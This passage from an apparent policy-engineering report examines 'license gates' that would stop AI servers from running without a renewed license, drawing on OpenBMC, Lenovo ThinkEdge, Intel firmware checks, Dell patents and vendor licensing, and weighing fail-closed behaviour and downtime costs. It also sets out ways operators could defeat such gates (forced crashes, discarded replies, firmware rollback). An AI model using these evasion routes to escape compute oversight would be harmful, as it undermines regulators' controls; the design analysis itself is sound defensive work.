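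A license gate could run at the same point in the startup sequence but would need different rules. An operator could clear the existing block with a restart. That block also lets the server start unless the BMC has found a reason to stop it, so nothing prevents the start if the program that looks for problems crashes. A license gate would need the opposite default, keeping the server off until the BMC has found a valid license.

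The first version of this block had a serious bug. OpenBMC uses systemd, a standard Linux program that starts other programs, called services, in the right order. A target is a milestone that groups services, and one target groups those that power on a server. According to OpenBMC's change log, Geissler attached the block to that target in May 2020. He tested it and confirmed that the target did not complete while an error was unresolved.

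The server powered on anyway. Geissler explained in *bootblock* that systemd starts a target's services before the conditions attached to the target have been met. The block only kept systemd from marking the target as complete. The BMC waits for that mark before it reports that the power is on, so it could report a blocked server as off while the server was fully powered.

According to OpenBMC's records, the fix came on September 17, 2020, about four months after the block first appeared. Geissler moved the block to an earlier target, which the power-on services use to time their own start. He also moved a similar block for firmware updates. This time he tested whether the server itself stayed off.

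A license gate with the same bug would be worse than no gate, because the issuer would receive reports that an unlicensed server was off while it was running. The license check must therefore finish before any service that can turn on the power starts. Testers should measure the power directly instead of trusting the BMC's status. The BMC's reports to the issuer should also use the power-good signal, which OpenBMC already reads after a BMC restart to check whether the server is on.

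Another OpenBMC feature delays power-on until the BMC is ready. Some servers cannot power on until the BMC has collected data about their voltage regulators, but a user might send a power-on command before then. Geissler (2022), in *BMC Boot Ready*, considered hiding the power controls, returning an error, or queuing the command until the BMC was ready. He chose the queue because other software would not have to change, although a server might then power on later than the user expected.

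*Preventing a system power on before BMC Ready*, a 2023 mailing-list discussion, describes a window of about 30 seconds in which users could start a server too early, which led to roughly one bug report a month. The developers chose to return an error in such cases. In *bmc-ready*, Geissler then added an optional check that rejects power-on commands until the BMC is ready but still allows power-off. A related change by Geissler (2023) tells the user to try again in 10 seconds.

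When a person presses the button, returning an error also seems better for a license gate than queuing the request. A license might take days to arrive, and a server that suddenly started then could surprise a technician working on it. But the BMC should repeat an automatic start once it has a license. OpenBMC can power a server back on after an outage, and if the gate rejected that single attempt, the server could stay off even after its license arrived.

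The check also has to cover every route to the power controls. In the discussion that Geissler (2023) answered, developer Ed Tanous argued against putting the readiness check in the BMC's web server, because users could still send commands through IPMI, an older management protocol. He preferred to put it in the program that handles power, which is where it went. OpenBMC has since added another check there that can reject power-on commands during a firmware update.

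A license check at that point would still miss some restarts. In June 2022, OpenBMC developers found that when a host crashes, the BMC restarts it directly through systemd, without the usual request. The restart therefore skipped a check meant to prevent endless reboots. An operator controls the host's operating system and could crash it on purpose, so a license gate that checked only requests would be easy to avoid. A check in the earlier target that Geissler used for the error block would catch restarts that switch the power off and on again. OpenBMC also supports restarts that leave the power on, and these would need a second check in the sequence that starts the host.

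These mechanisms belong to OpenBMC's general state-management program. According to OpenBMC's records from 2021, servers that use the separate x86 power-control program do not have the general program installed. Many AI servers have Intel or AMD processors, so their manufacturers might have to build the license check into the x86 program instead.

Anyone who can log in to the BMC's command line could also interfere with the check. In February 2022, OpenBMC removed a setting that had prevented users from manually stopping power-related targets, on the grounds that people with that access should know what they are doing. Under a license gate, they may include an operator who wants to run an unlicensed server. The manufacturer would have to deny operators that access or put the final decision in a component that the BMC's main firmware cannot override.

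## Do any servers already refuse to start until they are authorized?

Lenovo sells small servers that can arrive locked and will not finish booting until the customer activates them through a Lenovo website. On some Intel server boards, a separate chip prevents startup until it has verified the firmware. These are the closest existing products to a license gate, but neither uses a license that expires. They also mostly protect the server's owner, whereas a license gate might have to work against the owner.

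### Activating a ThinkEdge server

Lenovo designed its ThinkEdge servers to run outside data centers, often in places with little physical security. *ThinkEdge Security*, a technical paper from Lenovo Press, describes the risk that thieves might take a whole server with its drives inside. The drives therefore encrypt their contents. The server stores the key in a secure chip and releases it only after activation.

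A new server comes with an activation code. Lenovo prints the code on a leaflet in the box, on a pull-out tab at the front of the server and on a sticker on the system board. The customer registers as an organization in Lenovo's online portal and claims the server by entering its machine type, serial number and activation code. After that, there are four ways to activate it:

- Over the internet, an administrator selects the server in the portal, and the server's BMC contacts the portal to finish the job. Lenovo's *Activate the system*, a manual page for the SE450 model, allows up to 15 minutes for this, after which the server powers on by itself.
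- With a Windows laptop, someone on site runs a Lenovo program that reaches the BMC by cable or over the local network.
- With a smartphone, someone on site uses a Lenovo app that connects to the server by USB cable or, on some models, Bluetooth. The phone supplies the internet connection.
- By telephone, someone on site reads out a challenge code from the BMC. An administrator enters it in the portal and reads back a response code, which the person on site types into the BMC. Lenovo reserves this method for sites where the others are impossible.

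The telephone method resembles the exchange of random numbers that Petrie proposed for AI chips, and it shows that a server without a network connection can still get individual permission to start. It would be tedious on a large scale, because a site with 1,000 servers on 90-day licenses would need about 11 calls a day.

The activation code proves only that someone has the server. If a thief intercepted a server before the customer claimed it, the thief would have all the information needed to claim it and could probably do so. A license gate meant to enforce export controls would need a stricter test.

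Until it is activated, the server interrupts its startup and displays the message "System is locked down and must be activated in order to complete booting". The message appears on the host's startup screen, so the host already has power and is running its boot firmware. The lock therefore acts later than a gate that withholds power, and it seems to depend on the boot firmware as well as the BMC.

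### Relocking, repairs and resale

A ThinkEdge server stays activated until something triggers the lock again. Every model has a sensor that detects an open cover, and two models can also count steps to detect someone carrying the server away. The sensors are off by default, but if one is turned on and detects tampering, the server enters what Lenovo calls System Lockdown Mode. According to a leaflet that Lenovo shipped with its servers in 2023, the server then cannot boot or read its encrypted drives. The customer has to authorize it again.

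Specific events trigger this lock rather than a timer, so an activated server can run indefinitely without contacting Lenovo. Lenovo keeps the drive key inside the server because these machines have to work when the network is down. Many companies store such keys on a central key server, but a machine that loses its connection to the key server cannot open its drives. Regular license check-ins would similarly make the server depend on a network connection.

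Lenovo also has a procedure for repairs that change a server's identity. Each ThinkEdge server has a unique key in its hardware, and the portal keeps a matching record. After a system board is replaced, the technician or a specially authorized user at the customer's organization must update that record. According to the SE450 manual, the customer is responsible for keeping the activation code, backing up the drive key and having its IT department available to activate the server when necessary.

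To resell servers, the seller selects them in the portal and downloads a file that lists them, along with a passphrase that expires after 24 hours. The buyer uploads the file and enters the passphrase, and the portal transfers ownership. The procedure does not require Lenovo to approve the buyer. A license gate for export control would need a transfer procedure mainly so that the issuer could approve the buyer.

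### The option to unlock the server locally

An earlier edition of Lenovo Press' *ThinkEdge Security* describes the lock as part of a Security Pack that customers could accept or decline when ordering. Lenovo offered the choice because some customers planned to keep their servers in secure places and might not need the pack. Buyers of the SE350 and SE450 could not change this choice after the server was manufactured. Those who chose the pack had to register with the portal, claim the server and activate it before they could use it.

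Lenovo later added an option to use the lock without the portal, which the 2023 leaflet marks as new. A customer who selects it receives a server already active. If the server locks after tampering, an administrator logs in to its BMC and unlocks it with an on-screen switch, without a Lenovo account or an internet connection.

Customers can move a server from local control to portal control, but not back. Lenovo suggests a customer might install software at a secure site under local control, then switch the server to portal control before sending it somewhere less safe.

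The new option suggests that some customers wanted protection against tampering without relying on a remote service. This is weak evidence of what customers will tolerate, because it comes from Lenovo's product range and not from sales figures. It also doesn't show how they would react to a license gate. Even under portal control, the customer's own administrator decides which servers to activate, so accepting the portal doesn't mean accepting an outside body that can refuse activation.

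Local control is also less secure. Lenovo's *Activate or unlock the system*, a manual page for the SE350 V2, warns that resetting the BMC to its factory settings restores the default password, which anyone can then use to unlock the server. A user can reset the BMC this way from the host's setup menu without the BMC password, so Lenovo advises customers to put a password on that menu too. It recommends portal control for the highest level of security.

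These passwords may stop a thief but would not stop an operator, who sets them. A license gate could not copy the ThinkEdge option of unlocking through the BMC, which is more convenient for customers, because a gate that the operator could unlock this way would enforce nothing.

### Intel's firmware check

A more common kind of startup lock checks the server's firmware instead of its owner. The U.S. standards agency NIST described the general approach in its 2018 guidelines on platform firmware resiliency (SP 800-193), which call for protecting firmware, detecting unauthorized changes and recovering from them.

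In Intel's implementation, a programmable logic chip acts as the root of trust. When the board receives power, the chip holds both the BMC and the host in reset while it checks the signatures on their stored firmware. If the firmware fails the check, the chip tries to restore it from a recovery copy. All of this happens on the board, so it doesn't need a network. Whoever holds the keys for signing firmware, usually the manufacturer, controls which firmware can pass the check.

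According to Intel's release notes for this chip, the BIOS, the BMC and the chip itself each have an active and a recovery copy of their firmware. The chip also monitors progress signals from the BMC and begins a recovery if none arrive for 25 minutes. This can happen even when nothing is broken. For example, technicians can force a firmware update by moving a jumper on the board, but this puts the BMC into a safe mode where it sends no progress signals, so the chip registers a failure when the 25 minutes run out.

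A license gate could not recover the way Intel's chip does, because the chip repairs damaged firmware from a good copy already on the board. A missing license has to come from the issuer, and storing a spare would only give the operator more time. Recovery copies also complicate adding a gate to servers already in use. If the manufacturer updated only the active copy, an operator could trigger a recovery to restore the older firmware, which has no gate, unless rollback protection rejected it.

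On these boards, the chip that checks the firmware also handles power sequencing. That makes it a promising place to make a license gate's final decision, because it could keep the host off even if an operator had altered the BMC's firmware. It would need to receive licenses through the BMC or another networked component, but it could check their signatures itself.

Intel's release notes also show that a startup lock is hard to get right. At least four releases changed how the chip handles a timer that monitors startup, and two of those changes fixed problems with warm resets, which restart the host without cutting its power. Another release fixed a bug that made the chip record a successful update after it had rejected older firmware. OpenBMC's developers had similar trouble with restarts and misleading status reports when they built their own startup block. A license gate would probably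 need similar repeated fixes, and some of its bugs would stop servers that had valid licenses.

### Licenses that BMCs already handle

Some software licenses for BMC features are permanent, and others expire. The keys described in Supermicro's *OOB Key Activation Guide* never expire, and each works on only one motherboard because Supermicro ties it to the BMC's network address. Dell offers trial licenses for some server management features, and customers must buy a perpetual license to keep them afterward. When a trial ends, the customer loses the features but can still start the server.

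Some inventors have moved license checks closer to startup. *License management using a basic input/output system (BIOS)* (Tonry and Samuel, 2019), a Dell patent, describes a BIOS that activates, monitors and enforces licenses. Another patent filing, *License Management In Pre-boot Environments*, covers obtaining or verifying a license, which may be stored in the BMC, before any operating system has finished booting. In that filing, a valid license lets a component turn on a feature, but the server does not need one to start.

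The most relevant patent, *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components* (2023), claims a server whose BMC slows its AI accelerators by different amounts when the machine draws too much power. The BMC can use "a policy or a license" to decide which accelerators to slow and by how much. In these claims, the license only affects how the BMC responds to excessive power draw, so an expired license would not slow the accelerators by itself.

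Dell appears to own this patent. The page *Mukund P. Khatri* on Patent Leaderboard, a private patent index, lists it among 11 patents the inventor received in 2025, all under Dell Products. Ballard, Jreij and colleagues (2023) also assigned Dell a related patent on networks of BMCs.

The patent's description comes much closer to a license gate than its claims do. A BMC receives a license from an online license manager, checks it and passes it to a second BMC on the accelerator tray. The second BMC enforces the license by, for example, setting the accelerators' clock speeds or the number of cores they can use. A license might allow two hours of use a day or apply only in certain places. In a sample price list, AI work costs $0.50 an hour and encryption costs $0.10. When the job ends, the second BMC returns the license and may power down idle cores.

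This design would give a BMC finer control over accelerators than the public documentation for NVIDIA's servers shows. Its commercial purpose is to let a company that leases out a server control how customers use the accelerators and charge them accordingly. Because the customers' interests differ from the company's, the license would have to restrain the person using the machine, as a license gate would. However, the patent doesn't show that Dell has built the design or that it would withstand an attack.

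The existing products and the patent differ in who grants permission and how often the server needs it:

| Case | Who grants permission | When the server checks again | Without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkEdge, portal control | The customer's administrator, through Lenovo's portal | After tampering | Keeps running once active; the customer can activate it by telephone |
| ThinkEdge, local control | Anyone with the BMC's administrator password | After tampering | Keeps running; an administrator can unlock it on site |
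| Intel's firmware check | Whoever signs the firmware | When the board receives power | Works normally |
| Dell's patent (features only) | An online license manager | For each job | If one BMC loses its connection, the other can relay the license |

### What is still unproven

Lenovo and Intel already sell much of what a license gate needs. Their products can identify a particular server, stop it from starting, accept permission without a network connection, lock again after an event and handle a replacement system board. None of them does this where permission must be renewed regularly, an outside party issues it and the operator wants to get around the lock.

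Regular renewal would make the gate much more dependent on the issuer. If Lenovo's portal went offline, customers could not use it to activate new servers or ones that had detected tampering, but all other servers would keep running. A long enough outage at a license issuer would stop every server that relied on its licenses. Over five years, a server with 90-day licenses would need about 20 successful authorizations, while a ThinkEdge server might need only one.

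An outside issuer would also have to decide whom to refuse. Lenovo runs the portal and could presumably block an activation, but the system is normally used to carry out the customer's decisions. Intel's chip enforces only the manufacturer's decision about which firmware may run. It accepts the same signed firmware from every owner, so a smuggler's server would pass the check.

Resistance to an unwilling operator is probably the hardest part of a license gate to test using existing products. Lenovo designed the ThinkEdge startup lock with thieves in mind, and they have physical access to the server. But the drives are also encrypted, so a thief who gets past the lock still can't read the data without the key. An AI accelerator needs no secret key to do calculations, so it would work normally if an operator defeated a license gate in the BMC. The gate would therefore have to succeed without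 a second layer of protection like encryption.

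## What should the server do when the license cannot be confirmed?

A license gate should stop a server whose operator has lost permission to run it, but not one whose network cable has broken. The BMC may be unable to tell these cases apart. When the issuer refuses a license, its reply crosses a network the operator controls, so the operator can discard the reply. The BMC then receives nothing, just as it would if the connection had failed.

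An operator can fake a lost connection, so the gate must eventually stop the server if it cannot confirm the license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses similar reasoning to conclude that an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch. Designers can still choose how long the gate waits and how abruptly it stops the server.

### Six causes and two kinds of error

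The BMC might fail to confirm a license for at least six reasons. A fail-open server would run in all of these cases, and a fail-closed server would stop.

| Cause | Fail-open | Fail-closed | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer refuses the license | The server runs against the issuer's decision | The server stops, as intended | Open: the issuer. Closed: the operator, if the refusal was a mistake |
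| The license expires before the operator renews it | The server runs without permission | Late paperwork stops the server | Open: the issuer. Closed: the operator |
| The issuer is unreachable | Any operator can keep running by disconnecting the server | Servers stop as their licenses run out | Open: the issuer. Closed: the operator, even if the issuer caused the outage |
| The clock or hour counter fails | An operator can keep running by breaking the counter | A faulty part stops a licensed server | Open: the issuer. Closed: the operator |
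| The BMC crashes or restarts | The host runs without a meter until the BMC returns | Every BMC firmware update stops the host | Open: the issuer, usually for minutes. Closed: the operator |
| A technician replaces the BMC | Each new BMC brings a new allowance | The repaired server stays off until the issuer approves the new BMC | Open: the issuer. Closed: the operator |

A license can expire even when nobody has withdrawn permission. Broadcom's support article *License shows expired status despite valid subscription* covers VMware Cloud Foundation, which companies use to run virtual machines in their own data centers. It describes customers who had paid for a valid subscription but saw a warning that their license had expired, because they had missed the deadline to update it, which comes every 180 days.

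Some products report which fault has occurred. An older Citrix network appliance gave separate notices for an expired license and for lost contact with its management server, but allowed a 30-day grace period for both. A license gate could also report the two faults separately and give them equal grace periods. Allowing more time for a lost connection would be a mistake, because operators with expired licenses would disconnect their servers to get the extra time.

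Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it ends up in a harmless state when something breaks. A train's brakes, for example, engage when they lose air pressure. The term is ambiguous for a license gate because operators and regulators disagree about which state is harmless. An operator would consider it safer to keep the server running, since stopping it loses work and may interrupt a service people need, while a regulator enforcing export controls or a halt would consider it safer to stop the server.

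Existing designs reflect both views. OpenBMC's documentation calls powering off a running system "very bad". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits inside each AI chip, each of which blocks part of the chip's logic until it receives a license. The circuits start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip is useless until someone licenses it.

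### When the BMC restarts but the host is running

BMCs restart for ordinary reasons, such as user requests, firmware updates and various errors (Geissler, 2020, *BMC Reset with Host Booted*). OpenBMC requires that a BMC restart never disturb a running host, so the BMC first reads the power-good signal. If the power is on, the BMC creates a marker file and runs its normal power-on sequence, but most programs in the sequence detect the file and report success without doing anything. This makes the BMC's records match the state of the machine while the power stays on. The BMC then contacts the host to check that it is running and goes through a similar procedure for the host's startup programs.

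A strict gate would break this rule. Petrie's circuits default to unlicensed after every power-on. If the BMC did the same after every restart, it would shut down the host each time an administrator updated the BMC's firmware.

The gate could also fail open by accident. If a programmer added the license check to the power-on sequence and copied the pattern of the existing programs, then after a BMC restart the check would find the marker file and report success without examining the license. If the check instead ignored the marker and found no license, the sequence would not complete, and the BMC could report a running host as off.

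A better design would run a separate license check that continues from where it stopped. After a restart, the BMC would read the remaining hours from protected memory and resume the count. The host would keep running unless the hours had run out, so a restart alone would never stop it. If the memory was damaged, the BMC could allow a day or so for the issuer to replace the license, but it would have to limit how often it granted this extra time.

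Google developer Broadbent wrote a change to OpenBMC's *phosphor-state-manager* that lets the BMC record deliberate reboots separately from crashes. These records could help an issuer notice a server whose BMC restarts suspiciously often. They would not show who was responsible, since an operator can request a reboot or cause a crash.

OpenBMC has to handle a host that doesn't respond after a BMC restart. According to Geissler, some manufacturers prefer to leave the host alone, while others want the BMC to reboot it. On IBM's systems, the host writes a particular value to a processor register once it can boot an operating system without the BMC's help. If the BMC finds that value, it leaves the host running even though the two cannot communicate. This is reasonable when a host doesn't respond, but a lack of response from the license issuer is different because the operator may have caused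 it.

A replacement BMC has no stored hours to resume. The host is normally off during the repair, so keeping it off until a license is confirmed interrupts no work, but it makes the repair take longer. The issuer's records may also show that the old BMC still holds a license. NVIDIA (2025) describes a similar problem with software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. If a virtual machine does not shut down cleanly, its license stays assigned to its old network address for seven days, and the license server can run out of licenses. NVIDIA recommends a shorter license period. With 90-day licenses, an issuer would need a way to cancel the old BMC's license immediately and evidence that the old BMC was not running in another server.

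### Checking only at startup

A gate could avoid disturbing running hosts by checking licenses only when a server starts. VMware Cloud Foundation works in a similar way. According to Broadcom's *Licensing for VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0* (2025), a customer who fails to report usage within 180 days can't create new workloads, but existing ones keep running without central management.

If a gate checked the license only at power-on, an AI server that started on the last day of its license could run without one until its next restart, which might be months later. Its operator would have a reason to postpone restarts, including those needed to install security updates. The gate would also miss some restarts, because OpenBMC's developers designed a way to reboot the operating system without cycling the server's power.

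Startup checks would affect a large cluster more, because some of its servers are always failing and restarting. If 1% of the servers still running had to restart each day, half the cluster would be off after about ten weeks. That might be fast enough to make smuggled hardware less valuable, but it would be too slow for a halt.

Startup checks would cause operators much less trouble when the issuer fails. Broadcom's *Impact and Monitoring of VCF Operations 9.1 and License Server Downtime* explains that workloads with valid licenses keep running if the license server goes down, but renewals due during the outage fail.

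### Warnings, slowdowns and shutdowns

Vendors of other licensed equipment usually give customers some time before enforcing an expired license. Cisco Meraki sells cloud-managed network equipment. Under its older "co-termination" licenses, all of a customer's devices share one expiration date. According to Cisco Meraki's *Co-Term License Problem*, the network works normally for 30 days after the license expires, while administrators receive weekly reminders. The devices then stop carrying users' traffic but continue to exchange management traffic, so they can detect when the customer has renewed. A BMC on standby power could likewise keep communicating and detect a renewal.

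A license gate should show administrators how much of the grace period remains, because an operator with 20 hours left needs to act differently from one with 20 days. Cisco Meraki does not show administrators how many days of grace remain.

Cisco Meraki's newer subscriptions have milder consequences when they lapse. According to *Meraki Subscription License Out of Compliance*, customers who do not renew within 30 days can no longer configure or monitor their devices. The devices keep their last valid settings, which suggests that they continue to carry traffic. The company recommends in its *Co-Termination Licensing FAQs* that customers switch to subscriptions when their old licenses expire. This milder approach works for Cisco Meraki because customers want the management service, but an operator who only wants an AI server to compute may not miss it.

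Cisco Meraki also treats a lost connection differently from an expired license. It explains that networks keep working without the cloud because the cloud handles management and configuration. A license gate could not tolerate a lost connection indefinitely, for the same reason that it fails closed.

NVIDIA slows its virtual GPUs instead of stopping them when a license cannot be confirmed. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that has not obtained a license currently runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed virtual machine that loses contact with the license server has a default grace period of seven days. Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a license. Customers who run their own license server can change the seven-day period, but a license gate could not let operators do this.

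An earlier version for graphics work degraded performance in two stages. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, an unlicensed machine was limited to 15 frames per second after 20 minutes, and its computing programs ran more slowly. After 24 hours, the limit fell to 3 frames per second and programs that used CUDA, NVIDIA's computing software, stopped working. Users would notice the first stage with most of a day left to fix the problem before the second.

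The more throttling slows a server, the better it enforces the license. An operator could make up for an 80% slowdown by running five times as many servers, at least for work that divides easily. Throttling to NVIDIA's idle level, however, is close to a shutdown.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a shutdown is often too drastic, partly because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. The paper reports simulations of an NVIDIA A100 chip running language-model calculations. Reducing the associativity of a shared on-chip memory, and so its capacity, to one-eighth slowed prompt processing by 80% but barely affected answer generation. Making the same memory respond up to eight times more slowly had roughly the opposite effect. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or 80 microseconds at 1 gigahertz. A BMC could not be this selective, because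 these controls would be inside the chip and the BMC's documented options are mostly power limits.

Where throttling is unavailable or too weak, the BMC has to stop the host. OpenBMC provides an orderly "soft" power-off, which has a time limit, and a forced "hard" one. The difference matters most when many servers work on one job. Suppose a training job runs on 1,000 servers and saves its state once an hour. If one server stops suddenly and the others cannot continue without it, the job loses half an hour of work on average, or 500 server-hours.

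With the sample 90-day license, the BMC could combine these responses. It would start warning the operator when 720 hours remained and repeat the warnings through the seven-day grace period. On the last day of that period, it would signal the host to save its work. When the grace period ended, it would start a soft power-off, then cut the power if the host was still running an hour later.

The server should also be able to restart during the grace period, since a refusal would turn an ordinary crash into a false stop.

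Cutting power at once makes sense only if the issuer believes each extra hour is dangerous, or if the BMC has strong evidence of tampering. A faulty sensor could produce the same evidence, though.

### Stopping and restarting a whole site

Cutting power is unlikely to overheat a server, because its chips stop producing heat almost immediately and servers have to survive ordinary power failures. The effect on the building may be harder to manage. A thousand DGX B300 servers can draw about 14.5 megawatts, and cooling equipment handling that load would have to adjust if they all stopped together. The gate should not control pumps or building fans, and the issuer could vary the license expiration times so that a site's servers do not all shut down at once.

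Restarting has similar problems. If the issuer returned after a long outage and licensed every server within a minute, all of them might try to start at the same time. The operator would need to stagger the starts, as after a power failure.

A power failure can also disable the equipment the gate needs to renew licenses. If the design erased licenses when the power failed, servers might need new ones before the site's network was working. OpenBMC can wait for the BMC to become ready before it restores power to the host, but that wait has a time limit, which could expire before a new license arrives.

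The license system might depend on a server that it has locked. Broadcom's *Unable to assign a license to the vCenter Server* describes a license server that runs as a virtual machine on a host whose license has expired. The host cannot start the virtual machine without a license, and it cannot get a license until the virtual machine is running. Broadcom's remedy is to set up a temporary host in 60-day evaluation mode. An AI site could avoid this problem by keeping any local license server, and the network equipment it needs, on machines that are not license-gated.

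### Emergency overrides and exemptions

Broadcom's temporary host is an emergency override that gives a customer 60 days of use by installing a new host. Like most such overrides, it can also be used when there is no emergency. Any override for a license gate would need a limit that a dishonest operator could not reset.

Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, which would allow time to restore a broken connection, and using satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. This preserves enforcement because the issuer still approves each chip. But it does not help if the issuer has failed, or if an emergency leaves no time to carry requests out and licenses back.

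A hospital might need a stronger guarantee that servers supporting patient care will keep running. The issuer could exempt those servers or give them a much longer grace period. Those servers would then be valuable to smugglers, since a BMC cannot detect whether its host is analyzing medical scans or training a prohibited model. The issuer could limit this risk by exempting only a few named servers and inspecting them. Hospitals could also keep their essential records on ordinary servers without a license gate.

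Alternatively, the BMC could disable only the accelerators of an unlicensed server, if it is able to. A hospital would then lose its AI services but still have access to its database.

Repair technicians need to start a server to test it, sometimes before a new BMC has a license. A repair license could allow eight hours of use. Three of these licenses a day would keep the server running continuously, so the issuer would have to limit how many it grants and might ask for the serial number of the failed part.

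Disaster recovery is harder because a backup site may have to start just when the network has failed. Storing licenses there in advance would solve the problem, but it would also let operators stockpile them, which the issuer has to prevent before a halt.

The BMC could instead offer a single emergency extension. Cisco Meraki has a similar button that lets eligible customers restart the grace period once. With a 30-day extension, a server with the sample license could run for 127 days after its last renewal instead of 97. The BMC would have to permanently record that the extension was used, or the operator could use it again.

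To cover its own outages, the issuer could sign one message that adds a week to every current license. The message would not be secret, so operators could download it from any public website, and each BMC would accept it once. The extension would also give an extra week to operators whose next renewal the issuer had planned to refuse. It would not work with BMCs that prevent license stockpiling by accepting only answers to a random number they generated.

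## How much downtime would the gate cause legitimate operators?

Hardware faults already interrupt large AI jobs several times a day, so a license gate that occasionally stopped one server by mistake would add little downtime. A fault at the issuer or in the gate's firmware is more dangerous because it could stop every server at once. Longer licenses give the issuer more time to repair some of these faults, but they also let a server run longer after the issuer decides to stop it.

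### License length and renewal

Let L be the length of a license and r the time between renewals. In the worst case, the issuer goes offline just before a server renews, when the server has L − r left on its license. An entitled server therefore keeps running through any outage shorter than L − r. Enforcement is slowest when the issuer decides to cut off a server just after renewing its license, because the server can keep running for up to L. A grace period adds its full length to both figures.

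| License | Outage that every entitled server survives | Longest run after the issuer decides to stop a server |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, renewed hourly | Up to 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days, renewed daily | Up to 29 days | 30 days |
| The 90-day sample license, renewed after 60 days, with 7 days of grace | Up to 37 days | 97 days |

These figures assume that a new license replaces the time left on the old one. If the BMC added the new time instead, a server that renewed a 30-day license every day would gain 29 days with each renewal and could accumulate more than a year of licensed time within a few weeks.

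Renewing more often increases the tolerance without slowing enforcement. For a 30-day license, renewing daily instead of every ten days raises the tolerance from 20 days to 29, and renewing hourly adds less than one more day. Any further increase requires a longer license, and each day of tolerance added that way also gives a smuggler another day of use.

Frequent renewal adds little overhead for connected servers. At one request an hour, a site with 1,000 servers would make 24,000 small requests a day. Frequent renewal is impractical when licenses are carried by hand or when each license uses up an eFuse.

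The same margin gives people time to correct mistakes. If the issuer refuses a renewal because a clerk mistyped a serial number, the operator has 29 days under the 30-day license to fix the error, but only 23 hours under the 24-hour one. With the 24-hour license, a refusal on a Friday evening could stop the server before anyone at the issuer returned to work.

### When one server stops by mistake

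Suppose a training job runs on 1,024 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server has a 0.1% chance per year of a false stop, perhaps because its hour counter fails. The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody has operated such a gate. If servers fail independently, the job would have about one false stop a year on average (1,024 × 0.001). Most large training jobs need all their servers at the same time, so a single stop would interrupt all 8,192 GPUs.

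Failures that are rare for any one component become frequent across a large cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI training, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average, the first link failure would probably interrupt the job in less than half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

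One false stop a year would be hard to notice among the interruptions that large training jobs already have. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware problems. At that rate, the 1,024-server job would have about 2.4 interruptions a day, or 860 a year. For the gate to increase that number by 10%, each server's chance of a false stop would have to be about 8% a year instead of 0.1%.

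Meta's older figures are higher. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is at least 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If the interruption rate keeps falling, false stops would make up a larger share of all interruptions but would still be rare.

Larger clusters would have more false stops. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or about 29,000 a year. The same 0.1% risk would add 12 or 13 false stops.

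An operator can usually replace a single stopped server with a spare. Meta keeps some GPUs on standby to avoid searching for replacements, which can take up to five minutes. Under a license gate, the spares would also need valid licenses to be usable.

Restarting the whole job takes Meta up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs and should take less on 8,192. If the 8,192-GPU job also loses half an hour of unsaved work, one false stop wastes up to about 5,500 GPU-hours. Newer training methods could reduce this loss. Salpekar and colleagues divide a cluster into replicas, groups of GPUs that each train on part of the data, so that the other replicas keep working while one recovers. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3.

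### The cost of stopping every server

Spares do not help if a bad signing key or a faulty firmware update stops every server. If the 1,024 servers are off for 12 hours, they lose 98,304 GPU-hours, which can be priced at GPU rental rates. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals put NVIDIA's H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October. Advertised prices had a preliminary median of $3.53.

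| Event | GPU-hours lost | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false stop, with 40 minutes lost | 5,461 | $15,000 | $19,000 |
| All servers off for 12 hours | 98,304 | $269,000 | $347,000 |

The 12-hour stop costs about 18 times as much as the isolated one, so at the lower price, one shared failure every 18 years would cost this operator about as much, on average, as one isolated false stop every year.

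The downtime would be small for a company that trains AI models. A 12-hour stop once a year would take up 0.14% of the operator's time. Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training, so it was already losing 3% to 5%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

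A 12-hour stop across a million GPUs would waste about $33 million of computing at the lower rental price. That figure excludes the harm to anyone who depends on a running service, such as a hospital that uses one for diagnosis. A company whose servers fail can normally move its work to another site or rent from another provider, but if the same issuer licenses all those machines, a shared failure could stop the alternatives as well.

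The chance of such a failure is also harder to estimate. An operator can measure how often counters break by watching thousands of them, but an issuer may have only one signing system. Its failure rate would depend on how carefully a few people tested updates and tracked expiry dates. Three well-documented incidents show how this testing and tracking can fail.

### A forgotten timeout, an expired certificate and a faulty update

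On August 12, 2008, some companies that had installed Update 2 for version 3.5 of VMware's server software, ESX or ESXi, could not start virtual machines, which are software versions of whole computers. VMware (2008) explained that it had mistakenly left a timeout enabled in the release. The software behaved as if it had expired, although the customers had done nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on what happened to virtual machines that were already running. Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, wrote that they should be fine. eWeek's *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update* says they shut down at midnight. Lowe's version is more likely, because VMware's notice mentions only failures to start virtual machines or move them between servers. Either way, a license gate that checked only at startup would limit the damage from a similar bug.

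Some customers got around the problem by setting their servers' clocks back to August 10 or 11. VMware warned that this could disrupt databases and email. A license gate designed to resist dishonest operators would reject a changed clock, so honest operators would have to wait for the issuer or manufacturer to fix the fault.

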